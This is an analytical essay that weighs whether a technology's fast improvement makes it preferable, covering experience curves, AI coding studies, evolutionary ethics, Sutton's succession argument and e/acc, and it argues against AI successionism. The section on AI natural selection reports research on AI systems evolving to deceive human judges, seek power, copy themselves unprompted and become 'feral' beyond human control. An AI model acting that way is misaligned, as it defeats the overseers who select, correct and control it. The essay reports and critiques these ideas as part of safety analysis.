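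### When choosing a technology improves it

Wright's law holds that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. If the percentage is 20, a gadget that costs $100 today will cost about $11 after ten doublings. The usual explanation is learning by doing, where makers and users find better methods as they go along.

Under the generalised form of Moore's law, costs instead fall by a fixed percentage every year. The two laws are hard to tell apart because production of a successful technology usually grows by a roughly constant factor each year, and then both predict the same thing. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast is too high or too low, the other's is nearly always off in the same direction and by a similar amount.

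The difference matters to buyers, however. If a technology improves with time alone, a buyer can wait until it is good enough, but if it improves with production, somebody has to buy it while it is still bad. It is hard to tell from the data which is true, since falling prices also lead people to buy more. Way and colleagues accept that production does not lower costs directly, but point out that it goes along with things that do, such as research and effort.

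"Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition" uses Wright's law to compare a rapid move to clean energy, which ends fossil fuel use by about 2050, with staying mainly on fossil fuels. It estimates about an 80% chance that the rapid move is cheaper, before counting any damage from climate change. The expected saving is about $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4% a year, and about $5 trillion at 5%. A slower move saves less because people keep paying for fossil fuels for decades and the clean technology becomes cheaper later. Here fast improvement is a good reason to choose the technology now, because choosing it helps it improve.

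The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 that sensible buyers can get stuck with a worse technology in these conditions. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first buyer and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it. Technology B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. After thirty adoptions each, both would be worth 13, and from then on B would be better. But the first buyer prefers 10 to 4 and takes A. Every later buyer does the same, because each adoption makes A slightly better, while B, which nobody has adopted, is still worth 4.

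In the main version of Arthur's model, some buyers initially prefer A, others prefer B, and they arrive in random order. If enough buyers who prefer A happen to arrive early, A becomes so good that even those who initially preferred B choose it, and the market is locked in. A technology's observed rate of improvement may therefore depend a lot on early luck with customers, and a neglected rival might have improved just as fast with the same support.

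People disagree about how often this happens. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, but the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence for a better layout was weak. A company that owned B could also break the deadlock by selling it below cost to the first thirty customers and recovering the money later. Arthur's basic model excludes this possibility because nobody owns either technology.

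### Four ways to respond to fast improvement

"We should prefer it because it improves faster" can mean that we should use the technology now, invest in it, wait for it to improve, or keep it alongside the alternative. Each option suits different circumstances.

| Response | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Use it now | It is already good enough, or its users receive the later improvements |
| Invest in it | The chooser's money or custom makes it improve faster |
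| Wait for it | Early buyers are stuck with the early version |
| Keep both | The forecast is uncertain, and running two systems costs little |

The same rate of improvement can give one buyer a reason to invest now and another a reason to wait. A government that buys solar panels by the million may help to lower their price, so a steep fall in price is a reason to invest. A householder's single order has no effect on the price, and the panels will stay on the roof for twenty-five years without improving. For the householder, the steep fall is a reason to wait, unless the savings on this year's electricity bill are worth more than the gain from waiting.

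The clearest case for waiting comes from space travel. In *Interstellar Travel*, Kennedy (2006) asks when a crew should leave for Barnard's Star, six light years away. If they leave too early, a faster ship built later will overtake them, but if they wait too long, people who left before them will already be there.

The reasoning takes only a little mathematics. Suppose a ship launched today would need J years, and the speed of ships grows at a rate r. A crew that waits w years arrives after

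w + J × e⁻ʳʷ

years in total. Waiting one more year costs a year but shortens the journey by about r times its length. It pays to wait as long as the saving is more than a year, so the best time to leave is when the journey has shrunk to 1/r years.

Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's answer that, with growth of 1.4% a year, the crew should leave in about 635 years, on a journey of 145 years. By the rule above, a 145-year journey is best if speed grows by about 0.7% a year, half the general growth rate. That would fit with physics, because a ship needs four times the energy to go twice as fast. On these figures, a crew that left a century too early would arrive about 45 years after the best-timed crew, and one that left a century too late would arrive almost 30 years after it.

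The case for waiting weakens as the journey gets shorter. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) considers a light-driven probe that could reach Alpha Centauri in 20 years. By the same rule, delaying such a probe would be worthwhile only if speeds were growing by more than about 5% a year.

Waiting is better in these cases because the travellers can't upgrade on the way. As Kennedy (2013) points out, their technology stays the same once they leave, while their resources steadily run down. Scientists running a long calculation can switch computers partway through, so they do better to start at once. Suppose the calculation would take five years on today's computer, and computers double in speed every two years. If the scientists wait 19 months and buy a better computer, they finish after about four and a half years. If they start today and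 move the unfinished work to the better computer after 19 months, they finish after about three and a half.

In a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, Kennedy says it would be wrong to put off a departure in the hope of a breakthrough, and irrational to ignore the best date that the known growth rate gives. The "incentive trap" of his title is the danger that everyone keeps waiting for someone else's faster ship. If learning by doing applies to starships, the trap is worse, because ships won't get faster while everyone waits to build them.

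Rapid progress can be a reason to delay adopting a technology. The more a machine improves by next year, the more an early buyer loses by being stuck with this year's model. The case for delay is stronger still when the decision is irreversible, as it would be if people gave machines authority they could not take back.

Using both technologies is often the cheapest way to deal with an uncertain forecast. The walnut farm could lease the old machine for most of its crop and a small new one for the rest. It would then learn how fast the new machine improves, and it would still have a working sheller if that improvement stopped. This costs more than leasing only the machine that turns out to be better, but nobody knows in advance which one that will be.

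### When a fast part belongs to a slow process

The overtaking formula also goes wrong if the growth rate describes only part of the job, as with the coding in the ten-week project described earlier. If half of a process runs ten times faster and the other half does not change, the whole takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it runs only about 1.8 times faster. In general, if a part that takes up a share p of the time becomes k times faster, the whole becomes

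1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. However large k gets, the whole can never become more than 1 / (1 − p) times faster, which is twice as fast when p is one half.

Suppose the fast half doubles in speed every year. The whole process runs 1.33 times as fast as at the start after one year, 1.6 times after two, 1.78 times after three and 1.88 times after four. Its yearly growth drops from 33% to 20%, 11% and then 6%, even though the fast half keeps doubling in speed. The whole process can never run more than twice as fast as at the start, because the other half takes as long as before. A forecaster who puts the fast half's growth rate into the overtaking formula will predict an overtaking that may never happen. Solar power has a mild version of this problem, because mounting, wiring and installation have not become cheaper as quickly as the panels.

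Software development offers good evidence on this question because AI has made writing code so much faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for checking, and merging adds it to the main program.

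The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers started using AI tools at different times. The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after the start. To account for general trends, they also used data from colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Company-wide changes caused some of that rise, and the main estimate of AI's own effect is a factor of 1.46. Developers' output rose about 12% when they first adopted the tools, and rose further the more they used them. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods put the average gain from adoption at only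 about 14% and 18%, with weak statistical support, although He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that builds over time.

Meanwhile, human review did not keep up. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were 310 by the end, so the number that no human reviewed rose from roughly 11 to 99.

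The company therefore got around its bottleneck partly by doing less of the slow part. This may have been harmless. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. But these measures would not detect problems that take longer to appear, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain. The researchers also had no measure of the extra code's value. They consider the company an unusually favourable case because it had unlimited spending on AI tools and many new projects. In its older code, the gain from adoption was about 12% and not statistically significant.

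The earlier figures for coding activity and software releases come from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They then measured the tools' effect at successive stages, from single lines of code to releases, the finished versions offered to users. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

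| Stage | Output after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to the human work that remains at each stage. From their data, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value below 1 means that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. In a simple version of their model that weights the two equally, doubling AI's output raises the final product by 21%, while an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%.

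The effect on the public is smaller still. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps during the apps' first three months has not increased in any of them. A growing share of new apps fails to find even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell from their data whether the extra apps are poor or people need more time to discover the good ones. Their study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

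An earlier study of 160,000 developers, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised developers' code output by 3.6%.

AI may learn to review code and manage releases as well as it writes code, in which case the human stages would stop holding it back. The model of Demirer and colleagues allows for this. But these are different tasks from the one AI is improving at so quickly now, so a defender of the argument from speed needs separate evidence that AI will become as good at them. The rise of automated review at one company shows that machines can take over the checking, but not yet that they check as well as people do.

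### When speed is a good reason

Faster improvement is a good reason to prefer a technology if the measured rate covers the whole job and comes from a long enough record. Its later gains must also outweigh its earlier losses while the chooser still needs it, even if the trend turns out somewhat worse than expected, and the chooser must be able to receive the later improvements or help cause them. Someone who can switch easily has no reason to use the worse option before it overtakes the alternative, unless it needs early customers in order to improve.

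A country planning its electricity supply in 2010 had a fairly good case for solar power on these grounds. Solar prices had been falling for three decades, the country would need electricity indefinitely, and its own orders could help lower prices further. The main doubt was about the parts of the system that were improving more slowly. By contrast, a patient who needs an operation on Tuesday should choose the surgeon who will be better that day, even if the other is improving faster.

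## Checking whether a more advanced system is a more valuable one

Even if a machine has overtaken people at some task, the argument from speed still depends on its third step, that what is more advanced is better. Farmers can accept this step when they compare walnut machines, because they all want shelled walnuts. People do not agree in the same way on what a species or a civilisation is for, so anyone who ranks humans and machines from primitive to advanced has to explain why a higher rank is better.

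### Spencer's ladder and Huxley's garden

Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", argued in *Progress: Its Law and Cause* (1857) that everything develops from the simple and uniform to the complex and varied, including solar systems, embryos and nations. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879) he extended this to morals, arguing that conduct evolves as creatures fit their actions better to their ends. A microscopic pond animal swims about at random and lives if it happens to bump into food, while a human being plans for next winter. According to Spencer, the conduct we call good is the most evolved kind, in which people keep themselves alive, bring up children and let others do the same.

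Spencer's most evolved society is peaceful and cooperative, which makes his theory more attractive than its reputation suggests. But he held that life is worth having only if it brings more pleasure than pain. On that principle, highly evolved conduct that made everyone miserable would be bad. In his system, then, pleasure makes things good, and being evolved is at most a sign that something is good.

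The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, attacked the link between evolution and morality in "Evolution and Ethics", a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1893. He thought people confuse "fittest" with "best" without noticing. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, he said, the fittest plants there might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red, because they suit the cold. Huxley called the struggle for existence the "cosmic process" and argued that ethical progress depends on combating it. In his view, a decent society tries to make as many people as possible fit to survive, including those who would lose an open struggle.

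In an introduction he added the following year, he compared such a society to a garden. The gardener builds a wall, pulls up the nettles and looks after plants that would die outside. The work has to continue, because the nettles come back as soon as it stops.

Critics objected that human sympathy is itself a product of evolution, so people who act on it aren't resisting the cosmic process. Huxley had already granted this in a note to the lecture. The gardener is as natural as the nettles, but still has to decide what to grow. If evolution produced both kindness and cruelty, their origin is no reason to prefer either. Likewise, even if intelligent machines are the next natural stage of evolution, that is no reason to prefer them.

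The ranking also depends on the criteria chosen by whoever makes it. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, points out that people who call general intelligence the summit of evolution measure success by technology and control of the environment, which are what general intelligence is good at. Horseshoe crabs do far better when measured by survival, having lasted over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. The comparison is a little unfair because horseshoe crabs are a group of species and *Homo sapiens* is only one. Klotz also separates survival value from usefulness and moral value, so the crabs' long survival gives us no reason to think that a crab's life is better than a person's.

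### Moore's open question

The philosopher G. E. Moore gave the best-known argument against Spencer in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that "good" doesn't mean "more evolved", because people who understand both expressions can still wonder whether a more evolved thing is good. If the two meant the same, asking "This is more evolved, but is it good?" would be like asking "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?", and anyone who understood the words would know the answer.

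Moore thought this would happen with any definition of "good" in terms of natural facts, including "pleasant". He concluded that goodness is a simple property that nobody can define, much as nobody can define yellow to a person who has never seen it. He accepted that more evolved things might also be better, but complained that Spencer did not seem to realise this was a separate claim.

Naturalists, who think that goodness is part of the natural world that science studies, have a good reply. For centuries people understood the word "water" and could sensibly have asked whether water was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, even though it was one. An open question therefore shows that two expressions differ in meaning, but they may still refer to the same thing. In the 1980s the American philosophers Richard Boyd and Nicholas Sturgeon argued that goodness might likewise be a natural property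 whose nature people have to discover.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons tried to revive Moore's argument in the early 1990s. They imagine a distant community whose word "good" tracks a different natural property from ours. If "good" worked like "water", the two communities would merely be talking about different things. Yet when one calls a lie good and the other denies it, they seem to disagree. Naturalists have replied, and the debate continues.

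Even if the naturalists are right, their view adds little support to the argument from speed. Chemists had to show that water is H₂O by taking it apart, putting it together and explaining how it behaves. Someone who says that goodness is the same thing as being advanced also needs evidence, and the obvious cases seem to count against the claim. A more advanced nerve gas, for example, is not a better thing to have in the world. Boyd's own proposal ties goodness to the satisfaction of human needs, so it gives little reason to replace human beings.

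A more modest claim is that advanced things *tend* to be good, but their track record varies by field. More advanced anaesthetics have mostly been better for patients, while more advanced weapons have often been worse for nearly everyone. There is no track record for artificial successors to humanity.

Some of the premise's appeal probably comes from the word "better". The philosopher Peter Geach observed in 1956 that "good" usually takes its meaning from the noun beside it. A good burglar opens locks quietly, but we can't conclude that he is a good man. Similarly, a machine can be a better translator or mathematician than any person. Tests of translation or mathematics can't establish that it is also "a better thing to exist", so that claim needs a separate argument.

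### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton's case for succession starts with a forecast. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he laid it out in four steps: the world has no consensus, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they will go on to reach superintelligence, which far exceeds the human level, and power will go to the most intelligent. He concluded that succession to digital intelligence "or augmented humans" is inevitable. Including augmented humans makes the conclusion much easier to defend, because it would hold even if people enhanced their own minds and stayed in charge, with no machine taking anyone's place.

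The world has no agreed plan, but countries have sometimes restrained a technology without one. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, every member of the United Nations eventually agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Restraining AI would be much harder, since its owners stand to gain far more from it than from a refrigerant. But Sutton's argument works only if restraint is impossible, and lack of consensus just makes it difficult.

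It seems likely that researchers will one day understand intelligence, since brains are physical. Sutton sets no date for this, and he thinks today's large language models are the wrong route because they imitate what people say and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. His forecast is about machines that nobody has built, so on his own view, the rapid improvement of language models is not much evidence for it.

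Going beyond the human level also seems possible, since nothing suggests that the human brain is the best that physics allows. Whether researchers will do so depends partly on people's choices, and the first step is supposed to show that nobody can stop them all.

One very good example supports the claim that intelligence brings power. Humans now decide the fate of gorillas, mostly because we are cleverer. Among humans the connection is much looser, because power also depends on property, law, armies and popularity. Sutton can reply that differences in intelligence among people are tiny compared with the gap between people and gorillas. He also defines intelligence in terms of achieving goals, and resources help with almost any goal. On that definition, his claim is plausible over a long enough period, unless people deliberately arrange things otherwise.

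Sutton calls the four steps "clear and sure to happen", but a reader can find every step likely and still be far from certain of the conclusion. If each step has a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the chance that all four happen is about 66%. At 80% each, it is about 41%.

Even if succession were certain, that wouldn't settle whether it is good or whether people may resist it. Everyone will die, but that doesn't make death good or medicine wrong. Doctors can't abolish death, but they have a lot of influence over when and how people die. Likewise, people who couldn't prevent succession might still delay it for a century or affect what kind of beings take over. Sutton agrees with much of this. He says that good and bad outcomes are both possible, and that we still have to ask how we should feel about his forecast.

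His own answer is that we should be proud. He describes four great stages of the universe: dust, stars, planets with life, and now designed beings. Until now, he says, the interesting things on Earth have been replicators, such as people, who can make intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works. He says engineers will understand the minds they design, so they can change them "in different ways and at different speeds", and those minds will design others.

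Today's systems fit this description badly. Engineers train them on huge amounts of data and often can't explain the results. Even if engineers understood them completely, design, like replication, is neither good nor bad in itself. People have designed both vaccines and landmines. If designed minds can change faster, they can get better or worse faster, depending on the aims of whoever changes them.

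Sutton himself describes one way a mind might get worse. A future AI could send copies of itself to learn about distant places or new subjects, then read everything they learned back into its own mind. He warns that the new material might contain viruses or hidden goals that could make the AI lose its mind. An AI that absorbed knowledge as fast as possible would improve on one measure while risking its own destruction.

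Sutton asks us to take "the point of view of the universe". The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick used almost the same phrase, but he meant that each individual's good counts as much as anyone else's, so the interests of living people still count in full. A point of view in which those interests don't count needs its own defence. A list of cosmic stages doesn't provide one, because someone else could choose different stages, such as dust, stars, planets, life and kindness.

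Sutton says we can choose to see AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel answers that the Nazis were human, and nobody would be comfortable handing power to a generation of them. Sutton replies that how people feel about change depends on how much they like the present, which he thinks is "pretty bad". Patel points out that Russians in the last years of the tsar had good reason to want change, but also good reason to ask which change they were getting. Patel has the stronger argument, because even if a bad present makes more of the alternatives improvements, we still don't know whether a given alternative is one of them.

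Sutton adds an important condition, that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. This sits awkwardly with his first step. If the world has no consensus, some people will refuse succession, and if it happens anyway, they will not have chosen it. Someone who takes the condition seriously would have to let people turn succession down, and could not also tell them that it is coming whatever they decide. (Sutton also says people should not feel entitled to control the future, which is a separate question from what the future is worth.)

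### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022. Its supporters want technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible. The physicist Guillaume Verdon published its founding text, "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets", under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. The "Notes" appeal to thermodynamics, whereas Spencer appealed to biology.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes the central passage of the "Notes", which draws on physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter can rearrange itself when energy flows through it. The "Notes" use this work to argue that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into more entropy (roughly, disorder). One goal of e/acc is to help speed up this process. Elsewhere the "Notes" describe the movement's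 aim as following the "will of the universe".

This is very loose as a forecast. A general tendency of matter to dissipate energy is compatible with artificial minds, but also with algae and thunderstorms, and it gives no rate at which any of them should spread.

Measuring a thing's value by how much free energy it turns into entropy has strange results. A resting person gives off about 100 watts of heat and an ordinary fan heater about 2,000, so by this standard the heater is worth twenty people. A supporter of e/acc could answer that only intelligence can find and use the largest sources of energy, such as the output of whole stars. That may be true, but it makes intelligence valuable only as a means of producing more entropy. A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* similarly argues that if your mathematics implies that a uniform cloud of gas has the most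 value, you should doubt the mathematics. The same commenter thinks successionism has better versions that don't try to maximise any such quantity.

The "Notes" also give no reason why it would be wrong for people to resist these futures. Unless the laws of physics make them so likely that they don't need our help, we have a choice about whether to help bring them about, and we can't use physics to decide which choice is right.

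The movement's other well-known text, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, relies mostly on a different argument, that technology has made people richer, healthier and freer. This is a much better argument, because it measures progress by something most people already value. It also counts against succession, since a future without people would score nothing on this measure, and Andreessen insists that people are "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". Someone who uses the manifesto's evidence to support the conclusions of the "Notes" is switching from one standard of progress to another.

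### Whether fast improvement can earn authority

Perhaps the faster-improving technology deserves to take over, as a hard-working employee deserves promotion. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the standard account of desert in "Justice and Personal Desert" (1963). He argues that whenever people deserve something, they deserve it because of some fact about themselves. A student can't deserve a high mark because it would please her mother. The fact must also suit what is deserved. Good exam answers suit a high mark, and a broken leg suits sympathy or compensation.

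Machines don't easily meet the requirement that desert rest on a fact about the deserving subject. An individual AI model usually stays much the same after its release until its makers replace it, so the fast improvement attributed to AI occurs across the series of models. The newest model doesn't deserve credit for being better than earlier ones, just as a runner doesn't deserve a medal because each generation of her family has been faster than the last. A machine that improved *itself* would be a better candidate, since its progress would at least be its own.

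Even then, its progress would have to be relevant to what it is supposed to deserve. Many sports clubs give a prize to the most improved player, but winning it doesn't qualify someone to be captain. A captain needs judgement and the team's trust, and a player can improve a lot without having either. Authority over a whole society requires more of both, along with honesty and concern for the people who live under it. Fast improvement is evidence of those qualities only if they are what has been improving.

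A defender can say that desert does not always require effort or free choice. Feinberg would agree, since a beauty contest rewards looks that nobody earned. A machine might therefore deserve a prize for the best proof whether or not it has a will of its own. But Feinberg also separates deserving an office from having a claim to it under the rules. A wise and honest presidential candidate can still lose, and the office then belongs to the winner. If the most deserving person in a country has no right to govern it without being chosen, a machine would also need more than desert to govern.

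### Whether AI evolves by natural selection

Writers since Butler have talked loosely about machines "evolving". If AI systems literally evolve by natural selection, biologists can be more definite about what they might become.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection applies to AI systems and that the results will be bad. Natural selection requires variation, traits that persist across generations, and differences in how successfully variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions. Hendrycks imagines companies that give their AI agents the rule "don't break the law", while less scrupulous rivals use "don't get caught breaking the law". Agents with the weaker rule have more options, so they tend to do better, and other companies copy them. Competition also pushes companies to drop human checks that slow them down. Hendrycks expects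 the most successful agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and largely indifferent to people, which he sums up as "selfish".

Speed makes this worse because evolution depends on the number of generations that pass. Hendrycks suggests that future AIs could be modified hundreds or thousands of times an hour. At a thousand an hour, about 700 million generations would fit into eighty years. The same number of human generations, at 25 years each, would take longer than the universe has existed. Companies today release a few major models a year, which would give only a few hundred generations in eighty years.

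If Hendrycks is right, the most evolved AIs would be the most capable but among the least decent, and faster evolution would produce them sooner. This is nearly the opposite of Spencer's view that more evolved means better.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Hendrycks's three conditions also hold for dog breeding. Dogs vary, they inherit their traits, and some have more puppies than others. But breeders choose which dogs have puppies, and a dog that bites people may be put down. Many breeds have become gentle and obedient as a result. Blind selection, where nobody chooses, does tend to produce selfish creatures, but under domestication the outcome depends on what the breeder wants.

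So far, people decide which AI systems to build, copy and release. Boudry and Friederich note that GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild. They don't think market competition has to change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and a bad accident can help ruin a company. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and its makers don't fully understand how it works. They also warn that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people breed dogs to fight and armies will want dangerous machines.

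The two sides agree that Hendrycks's argument would apply in the worst case, in which AI systems escaped human control and copied themselves in competition for computing power. Boudry and Friederich call such systems "feral". In an abstract posted by The Living Library under the title *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry make a similar distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios. In practice, the two sides disagree about how close AI systems are to becoming feral, and whether breeding them is safe in the meantime.

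A more advanced system may not be a more valuable one. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) accepts that people select AI for usefulness, so AI has no built-in drive to dominate. But it adds that the same selection favours flattery, because users like systems that please them. A flattering AI can reinforce people's unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors, while humans decide how much computing power each successor gets. That amount is the successor's fitness. Harris finds that if fitness comes partly from real ability and partly from deceiving the human judges, selection favours both.

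Suppose program A does work worth 8 points, and the judges give it 8. Program B does work worth 7 but makes it look 3 points better, so they give it 10. If the judges allocate computing power in proportion to the scores, and each program's descendants resemble it, B's line grows 1.25 times as fast as A's. If the two lines start out equal, B's is more than nine times as large after ten generations. The average quality of the work has then fallen from 7.5 to about 7.1, while the average score the judges give has risen from 9 to about 9.8.

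This bears on an exchange between Hendrycks and his critics. Boudry and Friederich reject the objection that the dog-breeding comparison fails because a selfish AI could pretend to be tame. They answer that an AI would have to be selfish already to want to pretend, so the objection assumes what it sets out to prove. But program B could mislead judges without wanting to, because any feature that leads them to overrate its work will spread. Harris recommends basing reproduction on objective tests that a program cannot pass through persuasion, though it is hard to write such a test for something like kindness. The model is also deliberately simple, in that its AIs don't communicate with each other or adjust their designs in response to how people behave.

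Harris also shows that evolution need not increase even fitness. The belief that it must goes back to a theorem of the statistician R. A. Fisher. Without mutation, the average fitness of a population rises in each generation by

variance of fitness / average fitness

Suppose half a population has one offspring each and the other half has three. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation's average is 2.5. Variance is never negative, so without mutation the average can never fall.

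With mutation, it can. Imagine two kinds of organism, each at its own peak of fitness. Offspring that differ from their parents slip down from the peak, and they slip further if the peak is narrow. In the model that Harris uses, the long-run growth rate of a population on such a peak is

f × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

Here f is the height of the peak, d is the number of ways in which organisms can vary, and ν measures how large mutations are compared with the width of the peak. With d = 2, a peak of height 10 with ν = 1 gives a growth rate of 3.8, while a lower but broader peak of height 6 with ν = 0.01 gives 5.4. The less fit but sturdier organisms therefore take over, which is known as the "survival of the flattest".

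Self-designing AIs might not improve either. Harris's basic model allows a line of programs in which each builds a successor half as fit as itself. To guarantee that fitness climbs to the highest level the programs can reach, Harris has to assume that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has a minimum chance of producing an exact, lasting copy of itself. Even then, fitness measures only what humans reward. If the harm a program can do has no limit, a population at maximum fitness can still be catastrophic for people.

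Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders can judge complex AIs only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare but disastrous failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being told to. They grant that this is not yet evolution but say it makes a feral state possible. Boudry holds that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction, as Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reports. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable test of when a system is becoming able to evolve, which would help settle how close the danger is.

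A third possibility, besides blind selection and human breeding, is that AIs plan their own development. Boudry and Friederich suggest that superintelligent AIs would do this, since they would have no reason to leave it to chance. This is close to Sutton's picture of AIs that design other AIs. Such a process could be extremely fast without being Darwinian. Its value would depend heavily on the aims of the first designers, because they would decide what counts as an improvement.

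### Why successionism spreads

The weak step from "advanced" to "valuable" may attract clever people because it relieves an uncomfortable tension, as the AI researcher Jan Kulveit suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Many people who build AI have heard that it might destroy humanity, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Some feel sad that machines may make human achievements pointless, or want to be on the winning side of history. The belief that AI succeeding humanity is a glorious next step resolves all of this by letting builders see themselves as heroes and the loss as progress.

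Kulveit thinks people assemble the belief from ideas already in circulation, including disgust at human cruelty, the fear of being prejudiced against digital minds, and the thought that AIs are our children. Moravec, for instance, called future machines our "mind children".

None of this shows that successionism is false, because people can hold a true belief for comforting reasons. Kulveit says he is setting truth aside to ask why the idea spreads, although he believes it is false and dangerous. One reader of the essay objected that somebody could write much the same piece about the fear of AI, which also offers its believers a heroic role. Still, if many AI developers came to favour succession, their agreement would be weaker evidence than usual, because they have a motive to believe in it.

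Kulveit's appendix does address whether the view is true. He warns that every genocidal ideology has claimed to know where history is going. That is a good reason for caution, but campaigners against slavery often thought history was on their side too. More usefully, he observes that successionists sometimes defend the mild claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had proved the bolder claim that whatever form arrives, if nobody prevents it, will be good. A person can accept the mild claim and still want to stop almost every succession that anyone is likely to bring about.

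## Working out whether progress is better for coming sooner

The fourth step of the argument from speed also favors haste, and the ordinary case for hurrying progress is good. In 1930 doctors could do little for most patients with bacterial pneumonia, but by 1945 they could cure many of them with penicillin. Had the drug arrived ten years earlier, many people who died in the meantime would have lived, and the medicine that built on it would probably have come earlier too. If life keeps improving, a society that gets a year ahead is also better off in every later year.

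### Ord's curve and its end date

The philosopher Toby Ord finds a gap in this reasoning in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research group Forethought. He pictures humanity's quality of life as a curve that generally rises over time, with the area under it representing the total value of the future. Advancing progress by a year moves the whole curve a year to the left, so that science, institutions and moral norms all reach each stage of development a year earlier.

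Economists often assume that progress continues forever, so there is always more of it to bring forward. But humanity will end one day, and whether faster progress is better depends on whether it would also bring that end forward. Faster progress wouldn't change the date of the sun's death, but a catastrophe that results from some future invention would come a year earlier if the invention did.

Suppose quality of life in year t is 10 + t, and humanity ends in year 100. The total is

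10 × 100 + 100² / 2 = 6,000

Now advance progress by a year, so that quality becomes 11 + t. If the end stays fixed, people still have 100 years, each one point better:

11 × 100 + 100² / 2 = 6,100

If the end also comes a year earlier, they have only 99:

11 × 99 + 99² / 2 = 5,989.5

The loss of 10.5 is the value of the first year. If the end also comes a year earlier, people live through the same history without its first year. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. If the end date is fixed, people still skip that year but gain an extra one at the end, worth 110.5.

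Nobody knows which kind of end awaits us, so let p be the probability that the end moves. Advancing progress breaks even when

(1 − p) × 100 = p × 10.5

which gives p = 100 / 110.5, or about 90%. In this example, then, advancing progress is a good bet unless we are more than 90% sure that it would bring the end forward. But the example is generous, because life just before the end is about eleven times as good as it is today. With a flatter curve, the break-even probability falls quickly.

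| Quality in year t | Gain if the end is fixed | Loss if the end moves | Break-even probability of a moving end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + t | 100 | 10.5 | 90% |
| 10 + t/10 | 10 | about 10 | 50% |
| 10 + t/100 | 1 | about 10 | 9% |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

Historians can show that life has improved enormously over the past two centuries, but the rate of improvement so far gives us no information about how things will eventually turn out.

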